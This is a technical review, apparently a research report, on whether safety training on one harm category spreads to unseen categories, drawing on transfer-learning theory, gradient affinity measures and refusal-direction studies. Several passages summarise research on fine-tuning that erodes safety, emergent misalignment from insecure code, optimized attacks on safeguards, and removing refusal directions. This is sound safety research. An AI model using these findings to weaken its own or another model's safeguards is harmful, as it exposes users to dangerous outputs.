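Suppose two companies both forbid harassment, but only one forbids imitating the style of a living author. If both use the same harassment examples and the same training method, they get the same model. That model handles each style request correctly under one policy and wrongly under the other, so its error rates under the two policies add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. Showing the model more style requests without the correct responses wouldn't help, however many there were.

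For any learning method and any number of examples, there is a target on which the method has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling at least half the inputs. This holds when the divergence is tiny but λ can be large, and when λ is tiny but the divergence can be large. In one construction, source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. Simple threshold rules can barely tell the two sets apart, but a rule that labels the source correctly mislabels the entire target.

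The same work casts doubt on the common remedy of giving extra weight to the source examples that most resemble the target. It describes two problems with identical training data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in the first problem, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the second. A developer who gave extra weight to the harassment examples that most resembled cybercrime likewise could not tell from the training data alone whether this would help or hurt.

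These theorems are compatible with safety training spreading, but they show that information about the right responses in the new category has to come from somewhere other than the safety examples. Pretraining is the obvious source, since a model trained on a great deal of text about law, medicine and ordinary decency already leans toward some of the possible policies before safety training begins.

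### Features that training never uses

A second body of theory assumes that tasks share a representation, meaning a set of features that the model computes from every input. Each task then combines those features in its own way. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, asked how well features learned on several training tasks serve a new one. Roughly, the extra error on the new task is at most

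(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)) + √(C(F) / m)

There are t training tasks with n examples each, and m examples of the new task. C(H) measures how complicated the features are to learn, and C(F) measures how complicated it is to learn to combine them. ν (nu) measures how diverse the training tasks are. If no training task uses some feature, training can't show whether the model has learned it correctly, and the theory gives no guarantee for a new task that needs it.

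Suppose that harmfulness depends on two features, personal malice and technical danger, and that each category gives them certain weights. In this simple linear case, ν is (up to a constant) the average squared weight in whichever direction the training categories use least:

| Training categories | Weights on malice and danger | ν |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment and stalking | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 |
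| Harassment and poisoning an acquaintance | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 |
| Harassment and nerve agents | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 |

With the same number of examples, the first term of the bound is five times smaller for the last pair than for the middle one. For harassment and stalking, it is infinite. Adding a hundred more categories that depend only on malice would leave ν at zero, so having more categories doesn't necessarily make a taxonomy more diverse. Training on illegal acts worked better than training on harassment, which fits this account, although the overlap between the training and test prompts could also explain the difference.

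In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) reached similar conclusions, but required that a good share of the source tasks have inputs that vary in every direction in which the target's inputs vary. Harassment requests would do badly on this condition if the target involved chemistry, because their chemical content rarely varies. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the stricter assumption that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, which separate harm categories violate almost by definition.

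Du and colleagues also discuss the case where the categories are a random sample, with no guarantee of diversity. An earlier result shows that the error may then shrink only as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of source tasks, however many examples each task has. At that rate, going from HarmBench's seven categories to SORRY-Bench's 44 would divide that part of the error by 2.5, while writing ten times as many harassment examples would not reduce it.

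The largest gap between this theory and safety training is that both sets of results assume some labelled examples of the new task, while a held-out category has none. With no examples (m = 0), the last term of the formula is infinite. Strictly, the theorems describe how quickly a model could learn a new category from a few examples, not how it behaves before seeing any.

The idea of an unused feature still makes sense in that case. If one linear refusal rule for all categories is trained on harassment, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to how strongly the feature appears in the example. If technical danger never appears in the harassment examples, its weight doesn't change. In a model that started as helpful-only, dangerous chemistry would then presumably do little to trigger a refusal.

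### Transfer that works better in one direction

The divergence between harassment and cybercrime is the same whichever one the model trains on, but spread needn't be symmetric. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, proposed a measure that depends on direction, the transfer exponent ρ (rho). It is the smallest number for which every available rule satisfies

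(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error)

where C is a constant, and excess error means error above that of the best available rule. Suppose C is 1 and a rule has an excess source error of 1%. Its excess target error is then at most 1% if ρ is 1, 10% if ρ is 2, and about 32% if ρ is 4. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) expresses the same idea as an effective amount of data, in which n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. At ρ = 2, then, 10,000 harassment examples would be worth roughly 100 direct examples of the new category.

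An example adapted from Hanneke and Kpotufe shows where the asymmetry comes from. Each harmful request has a severity from 0 to 1, and a rule refuses every request above some cut-off, ideally 0. In a "flagrant" category most requests are severe, and the share below severity s is s². In an "even" category the share is s. A rule that wrongly sets its cut-off at 0.1 misses only 1% of the flagrant requests but 10% of the even ones. Training on the flagrant category therefore leaves the cut-off poorly determined, and ρ is 2 in that direction. In the other direction ρ is ½, since a rule that misses 1% of the even requests misses just 0.01% of the flagrant ones.

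If harm categories behave like this, training on borderline examples should spread better than training on blatant ones. This prediction is testable, but the experiment with harassment and illegal acts provides no evidence for it, since the two categories affected each other about equally.

An exponent below 1, as in transfer from even to flagrant, means source data is more useful than target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. It can happen when the source has more cases near the boundary or cleaner labels. Super-transfer could give a model a recovered share above 1 without over-refusal.

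The exponent can also show that transfer is easy when the divergence suggests it is hard. In another of their examples, the source is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2, the target evenly over 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5. Source data is then as good as target data, apart from a constant factor, even though a standard divergence is 0.25, which seems to rule out reliable transfer with an error below 0.25. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) tries to fix the divergence instead, by comparing only rules that already do well on the source. The resulting measure can also change when the source and target are swapped.

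None of this removes the problem of λ. Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that the best rule for the source is also best for the target. *Help Me Help You* (2024) drops that assumption and has to add a fixed amount of error that better performance on the source can't reduce. The exponent is also hard to use for forecasting, because estimating it directly requires knowing how rules perform on the target.

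### What changes when the model is already pretrained

The classical theorems differ from safety training in other ways. They generally use one fixed measure of error, whereas a good response to a request about nerve agents is a refusal and a good response to someone considering self-harm is probably a supportive conversation. They assume a definite distribution of target inputs, which nobody has for a harm that doesn't exist yet. They also mostly don't cover starting from a pretrained model. Tripuraneni and colleagues, for example, left fine-tuning of the learned features to future work.

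Recent theory has made some progress on pretraining. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analysed networks that learn features on a source task and then train on a target task. Their simplest model gives an exact formula. With unlimited source data and very strong feature learning, the target loss approaches

(1 - q) × (1 - a²)

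where q is the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and a is the alignment between the two tasks (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated). A loss of 1 means that the network has learned nothing about the target. At q = 0.1, the loss is 0.17 for an alignment of 0.9, but 0.68 for an alignment of 0.5 and 0.90 for unrelated tasks. Because the alignment is squared, moderately related tasks help much less than one might expect. With too little source data, transfer can do harm, because the network learns features from noise.

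This has the same flaw as the diversity theorems when used to model spread to an unseen category. With no target examples, the full formula gives a loss of 1 regardless of alignment, because the network has to learn from the target how to use its features. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) also finds that reusing weights from one task can hurt performance on another, mainly when the two share very little knowledge, though only under stringent conditions.

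*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, a much simpler model that is easier to analyse can approximate fine-tuning. This model treats the output as a straight-line function of the change in weights, as do gradient-based estimates of task affinity. Too strong a penalty can make fine-tuning less effective. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) extended the same kind of theory to pretrained starting points and proved a guarantee about how performance improves with more examples. Their result helps explain why a short period of fine-tuning is often enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover a category with no examples.

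*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a bound for fine-tuned models that depends on how well the pretrained features transfer, how complex they are, how much the domains differ, and how well pretraining generalized. This bound does account for pretraining, but a developer would need values for all four factors to forecast anything with it.

### How many categories would be enough?

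Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, come closest to the question developers face. They describe the behaviour a developer wants as a large population of requirements, each with its own test inputs, measure of error and acceptable limit. A harm category fits this description of a requirement well. They ask whether a model trained on a sample of the requirements will meet the others.

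They leave open when training on some requirements leads a model to meet the rest. They mention one elementary bound for a finite set of possible models, but it offers little here. By a rough calculation, for the earlier example of a LoRA add-on with 524,000 numbers at 16 bits each, the bound would require about 290 million training categories to guarantee that the share of requirements the model fails is within ten percentage points of the share it fails in training.

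Checking a finished model takes far fewer categories. A developer could sample 60 categories at random, test the model on 35 requests from each, and accept it only if it stays within the limit in every one. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem, a model that is more than ten percentage points over the limit in more than 10% of all categories would have at most a 5% chance of passing. With 44 sampled categories, the same 5% bound applies only to models that are that far over the limit in more than about 14% of all categories, and with seven, in more than 86%.

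The guarantee requires the developer to finish the model before drawing the test categories, and to draw them independently from the population that matters. Existing taxonomies don't meet the second condition, because people compiled them by hand from company policies and earlier datasets. A harm nobody has thought of can't be in the sample, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

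## Measuring affinity between harm categories

A measure of task affinity is a numerical estimate of how much training a model on one task will help or hurt its performance on another. Researchers designed these measures so that they would not have to train on every combination of tasks. The measures start from the particular model a developer wants to train, which the theorems about transfer mostly leave out. In safety training, a task means responding safely to the requests in one harm category.

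All of these measures need example requests and safe answers from both categories. A developer could therefore use them to forecast spread to a category left out of training, but not to a harm that nobody has described yet.

### The effect of one training step

Training lowers a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the intended answers. The gradient of the loss has one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step on category A moves the weights a little way against A's gradient, gA. If the step is small, the loss on category B changes by about

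-η × (gA · gB)

where η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The dot product gA · gB comes from multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, and three harm categories with loss gradients gA = (3, 1), gB = (2, -1) and gC = (-1, 2). The dot product of gA and gB is 3 × 2 + 1 × (-1) = 5, so a gradient step on A lowers B's loss by about 0.05. The dot product of gA and gC is 3 × (-1) + 1 × 2 = -1, so the same step raises C's loss by about 0.01. Training on A should therefore make safe answers more likely in B and slightly less likely in C.

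Comparing gradients to measure affinity requires no training, only one backward pass through the model for each example. The gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion numbers, but a random projection can shrink it to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.

The estimate covers a single training step, but real training takes hundreds, and the gradients change along the way. The loss also differs from the harm rate, because a refusal can become much more probable and still not be the answer the model gives.

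### Gradient cosine

Categories with long gradients tend to have large dot products with all the others. The cosine removes this effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives a number between -1 and 1. In the example, it is 5 / (√10 × √5) = 0.71 for A and B, and -0.14 for A and C. However, the cosine does not show how large the effect will be.

In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) compared gradient cosines with measured transfer in small language models. Their 67 tasks were points of English grammar, such as when a sentence can contain the word "anything". They trained a separate copy of the model on each task and tested every copy on all the tasks. In the largest model, with 203 million parameters, the cosine correlated with measured transfer at 0.69, compared with 0.16 for shared vocabulary and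 0.33 for whether two tasks belonged to the same grammatical family. If harm categories behaved the same way, gradient cosines would predict spread better than shared words or the groupings in a taxonomy.

However, the test suited cosine similarity because training lasted at most 20 steps and Weber and colleagues isolated each grammar point by subtracting the gradient of an ungrammatical sentence from that of a nearly identical grammatical one. Harmful requests don't come in such closely matched pairs, although a safe and a harmful answer to the same request might work.

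The principal-gradient distance, another gradient comparison, did worse. It measures how far apart two tasks' gradients are, so a smaller distance should mean better transfer. (For gradients of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank pairs the same way.) In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) tested it on models that read molecules written as text. They saved versions of a model during pretraining and fine-tuned each on 36 tasks. The distance between the pretraining gradient and the task gradient didn't reliably predict performance. It also changed in a similar way over pretraining for every task, so it gave little indication of which tasks would benefit. This is only indirect evidence about harm categories, because the study compared versions of a model, not pairs of tasks.

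### Transfer has a direction, but a cosine does not

Cosine similarity between two categories is the same in both directions, but measured transfer can differ greatly by direction. In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on one task and then on another, for pairs drawn from 33 tasks. With 1,000 training examples per task, training first on the best question-answering task improved text classification scores by 37.3% on average, while training first on the best classification task improved question-answering scores by only 7.3%.

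The dot product is symmetric too, but a simple division gives it a direction. A one-step version of the recovered share could divide the effect of a step on A by the effect of a step on B itself:

(gA · gB) / (gB · gB)

In the example, this gives 5/5 = 1 for training on A and testing on B, but 5/10 = 0.5 for training on B and testing on A. They differ because B has the shorter gradient, so a step on B improves B less than a step on A improves A. This corrects only for scale and can't capture an asymmetry that develops later in training.

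### Task embeddings from Fisher information

A task embedding describes each task by a list of numbers, so that anyone can compare a new task with a library of old ones. Vu and colleagues adapted Task2Vec, a method for image tasks. They fine-tuned BERT on a task, ran the task's examples through the result, and recorded for each weight k

F(k) = average of (gradient of weight k)²

Each task's embedding is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which shows how sensitive the model's answers are to each weight. Ranking possible source tasks by the cosine between their embeddings and the target task's embedding generally worked better than choosing the source task with the most data.

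Squaring the gradients discards their signs, so Fisher embeddings can show that two tasks depend on the same weights but not whether training on each would move those weights in the same direction. This is a serious drawback for safety. If each category in the earlier example had a single training example, B's embedding would be (4, 1) and C's would be (1, 4). Their cosine is 8/17 = 0.47, which suggests moderate affinity. But the gradients themselves have a cosine of -0.8, so a training step on either category would hurt the other.

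Embeddings also save less work here than they did for Vu and colleagues, who needed a training run for every pair of tasks because they also trained BERT on the target task. A held-out harm category gets no training, so one run per training category fills a whole row of the transfer matrix. An embedding that requires fine-tuning on each category takes just as many runs. Computing the embeddings from the starting model, before any fine-tuning, would avoid those runs, but Vu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave better predictions when data was scarce. Using only part of the model also takes less compute. *Grad2Task* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) took gradients only for small add-on modules with less than 0.5% as many parameters as BERT.

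### Looking one step ahead

Lookahead affinity, which Fifty and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the training step instead of estimating its effect. The researcher updates the model on A, measures the new loss on B, and calculates

1 - (B's loss after the step / B's loss before it)

If a step on A lowers B's loss from 2.00 to 1.95, the affinity from A to B is 0.05/2.00 = 0.025. If a step on B lowers A's loss by the same 0.05, but from 0.50, the affinity from B to A is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. Affinity can therefore differ between the two directions. It also includes the effect of any curvature within the step, which the dot product misses.

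The method averages these scores over a run that trains on all the tasks together. This makes sense for deciding which tasks to combine, but it means the model trains on the harm category that was supposed to be held out. A developer could instead take the trial steps from a helpful-only model, though the scores would then apply only to the start of training.

### Estimating the effect of a mixture

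Because safety training normally mixes categories, estimates for single pairs are not enough. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, estimate the result for any subset of tasks without training on it. They first train one base model on all the tasks. Near that model's weights θ0, they treat the output f as a straight-line function of the weights θ:

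f(θ) ≈ f(θ0) + gradient of f at θ0 · (θ - θ0)

The best weights for a subset can then be found by logistic regression, with compressed gradients as inputs. The fitted weights give an estimated loss on each task in the subset. Repeating this for many random subsets shows how well task i does, on average, when task j is also in the subset.

With 100 tasks, training on every pair would mean training nearly 5,000 models. Li and colleagues estimated the pairwise affinities with 45 times less computation and a relative error of 5.7%, and those for larger subsets with 32 times less computation and an error of 2.7%. The straight-line approximation gets less accurate the further fine-tuning moves the weights. For T5, a language model, the error was about a thousand times larger when the weights had moved by 10% than when they had moved by 1%, though it was still small. Turning a helpful-only model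 into a safe one may be a bigger change than adjusting a base model that already knows every task.

The estimate has the same problem with held-out categories as lookahead affinity, because the base model trains on every category. It also scores each subset only on the categories in it. To forecast spread, a researcher would have to start from a helpful-only model and score each subset on the categories outside it.

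For seven harm categories, the methods in their published forms compare as follows:

| Method | Training runs | Distinguishes A to B from B to A? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product or cosine | None | No |
| Fisher embeddings compared by cosine | 7 | No |
| Lookahead affinity | 1, on all seven categories | Yes |
| Linearised estimate | 1, on all seven categories | Yes |
| Measuring spread directly | 7, one per category | Yes |

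Li and colleagues prefer their method to gradient similarity partly because gradients are noisy during training. They also cite an earlier finding that gradient similarity doesn't consistently track the results of joint training.

### Tracing harmful behaviour to training examples

Researchers have recently tested gradient signals on safety mostly to find out which training data makes a safe model harmful. These tests therefore cover how misbehaviour spreads and how safety is lost, but not how safety spreads.

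In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. They used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion, both already fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Then they tested whether the gradients of those answers were closer to the gradients of the insecure programs than to those of 6,000 matching secure programs.

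The accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure program gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was 0.604 for the fine-tuned Qwen and 0.865 for the fine-tuned Mistral. With gradients from the same models before the insecure-code training, it fell to 0.552 and 0.431. These scores are close to chance, and a developer needs the forecast before training. Even this version used harmful answers that existed only because someone had already trained the models.

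The result also depended on which model supplied the gradients. The fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.832 on Qwen's harmful answers, nearly as high as on its own. But the fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.247 on Mistral's harmful answers, which means it ranked the secure programs higher about three times out of four.

A second experiment by Reddy and colleagues went better, and it did make its prediction before training. They computed gradients for all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, using a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of a collection of unsafe answers, trained other models on the rest, and attacked them with text optimized to defeat their safety training:

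| Share of attacks that succeeded | All of Tulu 3 | After removal by gradient | After removal by an AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The AI judge read each example and scored how unsafe it looked, so the gradients evidently contained information that the judge did not get from the text. The improvement was moderate, however, and did not keep growing as more data was removed. Removing 40% of the data by gradient left the Llama model at 39%, no better than removing nothing. Ranking a million examples well enough to drop the worst fifth is also easier than predicting a harm rate.

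### Right order, wrong level

Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking data and predicting how much harm it does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They chose the examples either at random or by one of two published gradient methods, which they used to pick those that should damage safety least. Before fine-tuning, the standard version answered 6.2% of a set of harmful requests, and the two with extra safety training answered none. Afterwards the rates were:

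| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Random examples | Least harmful by method 1 | Least harmful by method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra training on 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training on about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The gradient methods picked less damaging examples in five of the six comparisons. But a favourable gradient score didn't mean the data was safe, since every model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict between gradients affects how much safety a model loses but isn't necessary for a large loss.

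The method of fine-tuning mattered even more than the choice of examples. After training all its weights on 100 random examples, the standard Llama answered 75.4% of the harmful requests, averaged over two runs. With LoRA, it answered 2.4%. The learning rates also differed, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference. Still, a cosine computed over the full weights from the data and the starting model would be identical in both cases.

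### When a dot product of zero is misleading

If harmless fine-tuning has a dot product of zero with safety, one might expect it to leave safety alone. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this protection doesn't last. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

-t × g + ½ × t² × (rate at which g changes along its own direction)

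where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning data at the start. Suppose that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the space of weights, and that g has no component along them. The first term then does no damage. The second can still push the weights along the sensitive directions, because the gradient turns as the weights change. That movement grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove this for the early part of training, on the assumption that the gradient does turn towards the sensitive directions. They didn't measure the turning itself, which would take too much computation.

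Their theory also assumes that the original model is already as safe as training can make it. At that point the safety gradient is zero, so its dot product with any other gradient is also zero, and a first-order estimate can't distinguish dangerous from harmless data. A helpful-only model is far from that point. The dot product may therefore work better for forecasting the spread of safety than for forecasting its loss, though none of these experiments tests that.

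To get around the problem, Springer and colleagues used an overlap score built from the Fisher matrix F of 100 safe answers:

overlap = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

ΔW is the change in the weights due to fine-tuning, after a random projection to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. The score is high when fine-tuning has moved the weights in directions that strongly affect safe answers. They compared it with harmfulness, which a judge model scored from 1 to 5 on 520 harmful requests. With all the weights trained, the average scores were:

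| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient as damaging | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

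The overlap was high for the bad advice and the openly harmful examples, and much lower for the first three datasets. But it didn't clearly separate the gradient-chosen Alpaca examples from the harmless data, and a warning would have been most useful there because those examples look harmless. The maths problems also fit the score poorly, since they made Qwen almost as harmful as the risky financial advice did. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

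Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the change in weights, which exists only after fine-tuning. By then, a developer could test the model directly on harmful requests. The score might still help with harms for which nobody has written test requests, if the safe answers used for the Fisher matrix are relevant to those harms.

The gradient-chosen Alpaca examples are a small success for prediction, because they were selected before training. In full fine-tuning, they made Llama far more harmful than random examples did. But with LoRA they scored 1.18 and the random examples scored 1.31, so the selection made no useful difference.

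### A warning sign from refusals

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested refusal loss, a measure that doesn't use gradients. Refusal loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to answering a request with "I can't fulfill that request." Fine-tuning a model on helpful answers to harmless requests it wrongly refuses teaches it to stop refusing them, and this change may carry over to harmful requests. A low refusal loss on a training request means the model is likely to refuse it, so training on a helpful answer has to reduce that tendency more.

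They took 100 ordinary requests and rewrote each in four ways that made refusal progressively more likely, while keeping the original harmless answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set of rewrites:

| Refusal loss before training | Requests refused before training | Harmfulness after training (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
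| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

Harmfulness was 1.01 before any fine-tuning and 1.00 after training on the original requests. Before training, the measure ranked all four sets correctly. This is encouraging, but a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, and each set had only one training run.

In another experiment, the model's initial refusal rate on harmless requests barely predicted how often it complied with harmful ones after training. Wang and colleagues made the harmless requests look suspicious by adding one, two or four alarming keywords at the beginning, at the end or in scattered positions. Across the nine combinations, the rank correlation between the two rates was only 0.10. With four keywords at the end, the model initially refused 94% of the harmless requests and, after training, complied with 5% of the harmful ones. With the same four keywords scattered, it initially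 refused 91% and later complied with 69%.

They explain this by saying that when keywords are in a fixed place, the model can take a shortcut and learn to ignore words in that position, leaving its other refusals as they were. When keywords are scattered, the model can't use this shortcut, so it learns to refuse less in general. The researchers have no way to measure in advance whether an arbitrary dataset allows a shortcut. The same question matters for safety training, where a model might learn to refuse a recognizable style of harassment prompt without becoming safer elsewhere.

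Wang and colleagues also compared the changes in weights after 25 training steps, across one type of weight matrix. The change from openly harmful training had a cosine of 0.14 with the change from the suspicious-looking rewrites and 0.11 with the change from the original harmless requests. These cosines are nearly the same, even though the two harmless datasets have very different effects on safety. In the 5% of weights where those two datasets had produced the most different changes, the cosines were 0.13 and 0.04. An overall cosine can hide the part of a change that matters, because most of the change may be common to all fine-tuning.

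### What a table of harm categories would take

A researcher would need a helpful-only model and a few hundred requests with safe answers for each category. They would average the gradients within each category and then compare the averages in pairs, which makes 21 comparisons for seven categories. At Reddy and colleagues' speed on eight H100 processors, 500 examples per category would take about 14 seconds with their small model and perhaps a few minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model. All 44 categories of SORRY-Bench, with 946 pairs, would probably take less than half an hour.

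Seven LoRA runs on a small model also take little compute, so gradients would save little on a single small matrix. They would help more with large models and with mixtures. To first order, a mixture's effect is the weighted average of its categories' effects, so the same seven gradients give an estimate for every possible mixture. But this average cannot capture any added benefit from variety itself, which the theory of diverse training tasks suggests might exist. The linearised estimate fits the categories jointly and could in principle show such a benefit.

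The raw cosines might all be high, because safe answers in every category tend to include a refusal, and learning to refuse would dominate every gradient. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though they push the second weight in opposite directions. Subtracting the average gradient, (10, 0), reveals this difference, but the resulting cosine shows only whether spread will be above or below average. Del Pinal and colleagues' models improved in every category, whichever one they were trained on, as we would expect if the gradients shared a large component.

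We could trust the table only after comparing it with measured spread. Del Pinal and colleagues measured two rows, which give ten off-diagonal cells. A gradient measure would have to predict those cells better than the column averages do. Their results can't show much about asymmetry, because they measured only one pair of categories in both directions.

None of these gradient studies reports affinities for each pair of harm categories. Reddy and colleagues tested only the general loss of safety and list the lack of tests on specific harms as a limitation. They point out that their unsafe answers are labeled by harm category, so a team building a medical assistant could remove only the training examples closest to answers that endanger public health. This would show which harms ordinary data makes worse, but predicting how safety spreads would require the gradients of safe answers in each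 category.

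## Whether models represent harms together or separately

Gradients show how training on a category would change a model's weights. Another approach is to check whether the model represents all harms with one shared feature. If it does, and safety training links that feature to refusal, then training on harassment should also make the model refuse cybercrime requests. But if each harm has its own feature, linking the harassment feature to refusal shouldn't affect how the model responds to cybercrime requests.

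A model could also have both kinds of feature. Suppose three numbers describe how harmful requests differ from harmless ones. The first tracks harm in general, the second only harassment and the third only cybercrime. The average harassment request is at (3, 4, 0) and the average cybercrime request at (3, 0, 4). A simple refusal rule trained only on harassment gets weights proportional to (3, 4, 0). It then scores harassment at 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 and cybercrime at 3 × 3 = 9. The ratio of the scores, 0.36, is also the cosine between the two categories. But the cosine doesn't determine how far refusal spreads, because that also depends on the model's cut-off for refusing. With a cut-off of 8, the model refuses both categories, but with a cut-off of 10 it refuses only harassment.

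### Finding a direction by subtraction

As a model processes a request, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. To find a harm direction, researchers average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. They can then measure how far a new request's activations lie along this direction. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they can add it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or suppress it.

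A direction found this way may reflect the wording of the requests rather than their harmfulness. Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions in checkpoints from throughout Olmo 3 7B's training, using Alpaca instructions as the harmless requests. Even near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing, the directions separated harmful from harmless test requests very well. Rewording the test requests lowered the early AUC in some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it stayed close to perfect for violence and privacy. The untrained model scored near chance only on test sets whose harmless requests kept the structure of the harmful ones.

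Two harm categories could look separate in one layer and similar in another, because the direction for even a single category can change between layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared self-harm directions across layers in several models. Directions in neighbouring layers had cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but those in the first and last thirds of a model had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38.

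Models' activations contain information about which kind of harm a request involves. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple classifier identified ten harm categories from the activations at the end of a request, with AUCs from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. The average AUC was already 0.903 at the first layer, where individual words probably account for much of the signal. But a classifier can find information that doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

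### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A helpful-only model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research that found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Harmfulness shows up at the last word of the user's request.

If safety training on harassment teaches a model to refuse whatever it already recognises as harmful, the model should also refuse other kinds of harm that it recognises. The training should spread less to other kinds of harm if it mostly teaches the model to recognise harassment.

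Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness affects refusal but doesn't fully control it. The finished Olmo model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless requests. Steering the model towards harmfulness made it refuse far more, sometimes nearly everything, but steering it away from harmfulness reduced refusals only modestly.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction whose removal reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They treated all harmful requests as one class, so their experiment wasn't designed to find differences between categories, though the result might suggest that safety training on any category would reach all the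 others.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech and help with crime, but also of requests too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal (a cosine near zero).

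Only six of the 11 types concern safety or content policy. Their directions were more alike than the rest, so the typical cosine probably understates the similarity between harm categories. But most of the directions used the same pool of harmless requests, so any peculiarity of that pool would appear in all of those directions and make them look more alike.

Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful test requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues also found similar trade-offs at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Some produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers,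 and others led the model to point out that it isn't human.

To explain this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active across all the refusal types, while many others were active in only one or a few, such as a feature for legal disclaimers. The features most associated with refusal could reconstruct each type's direction with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of largely the same features.

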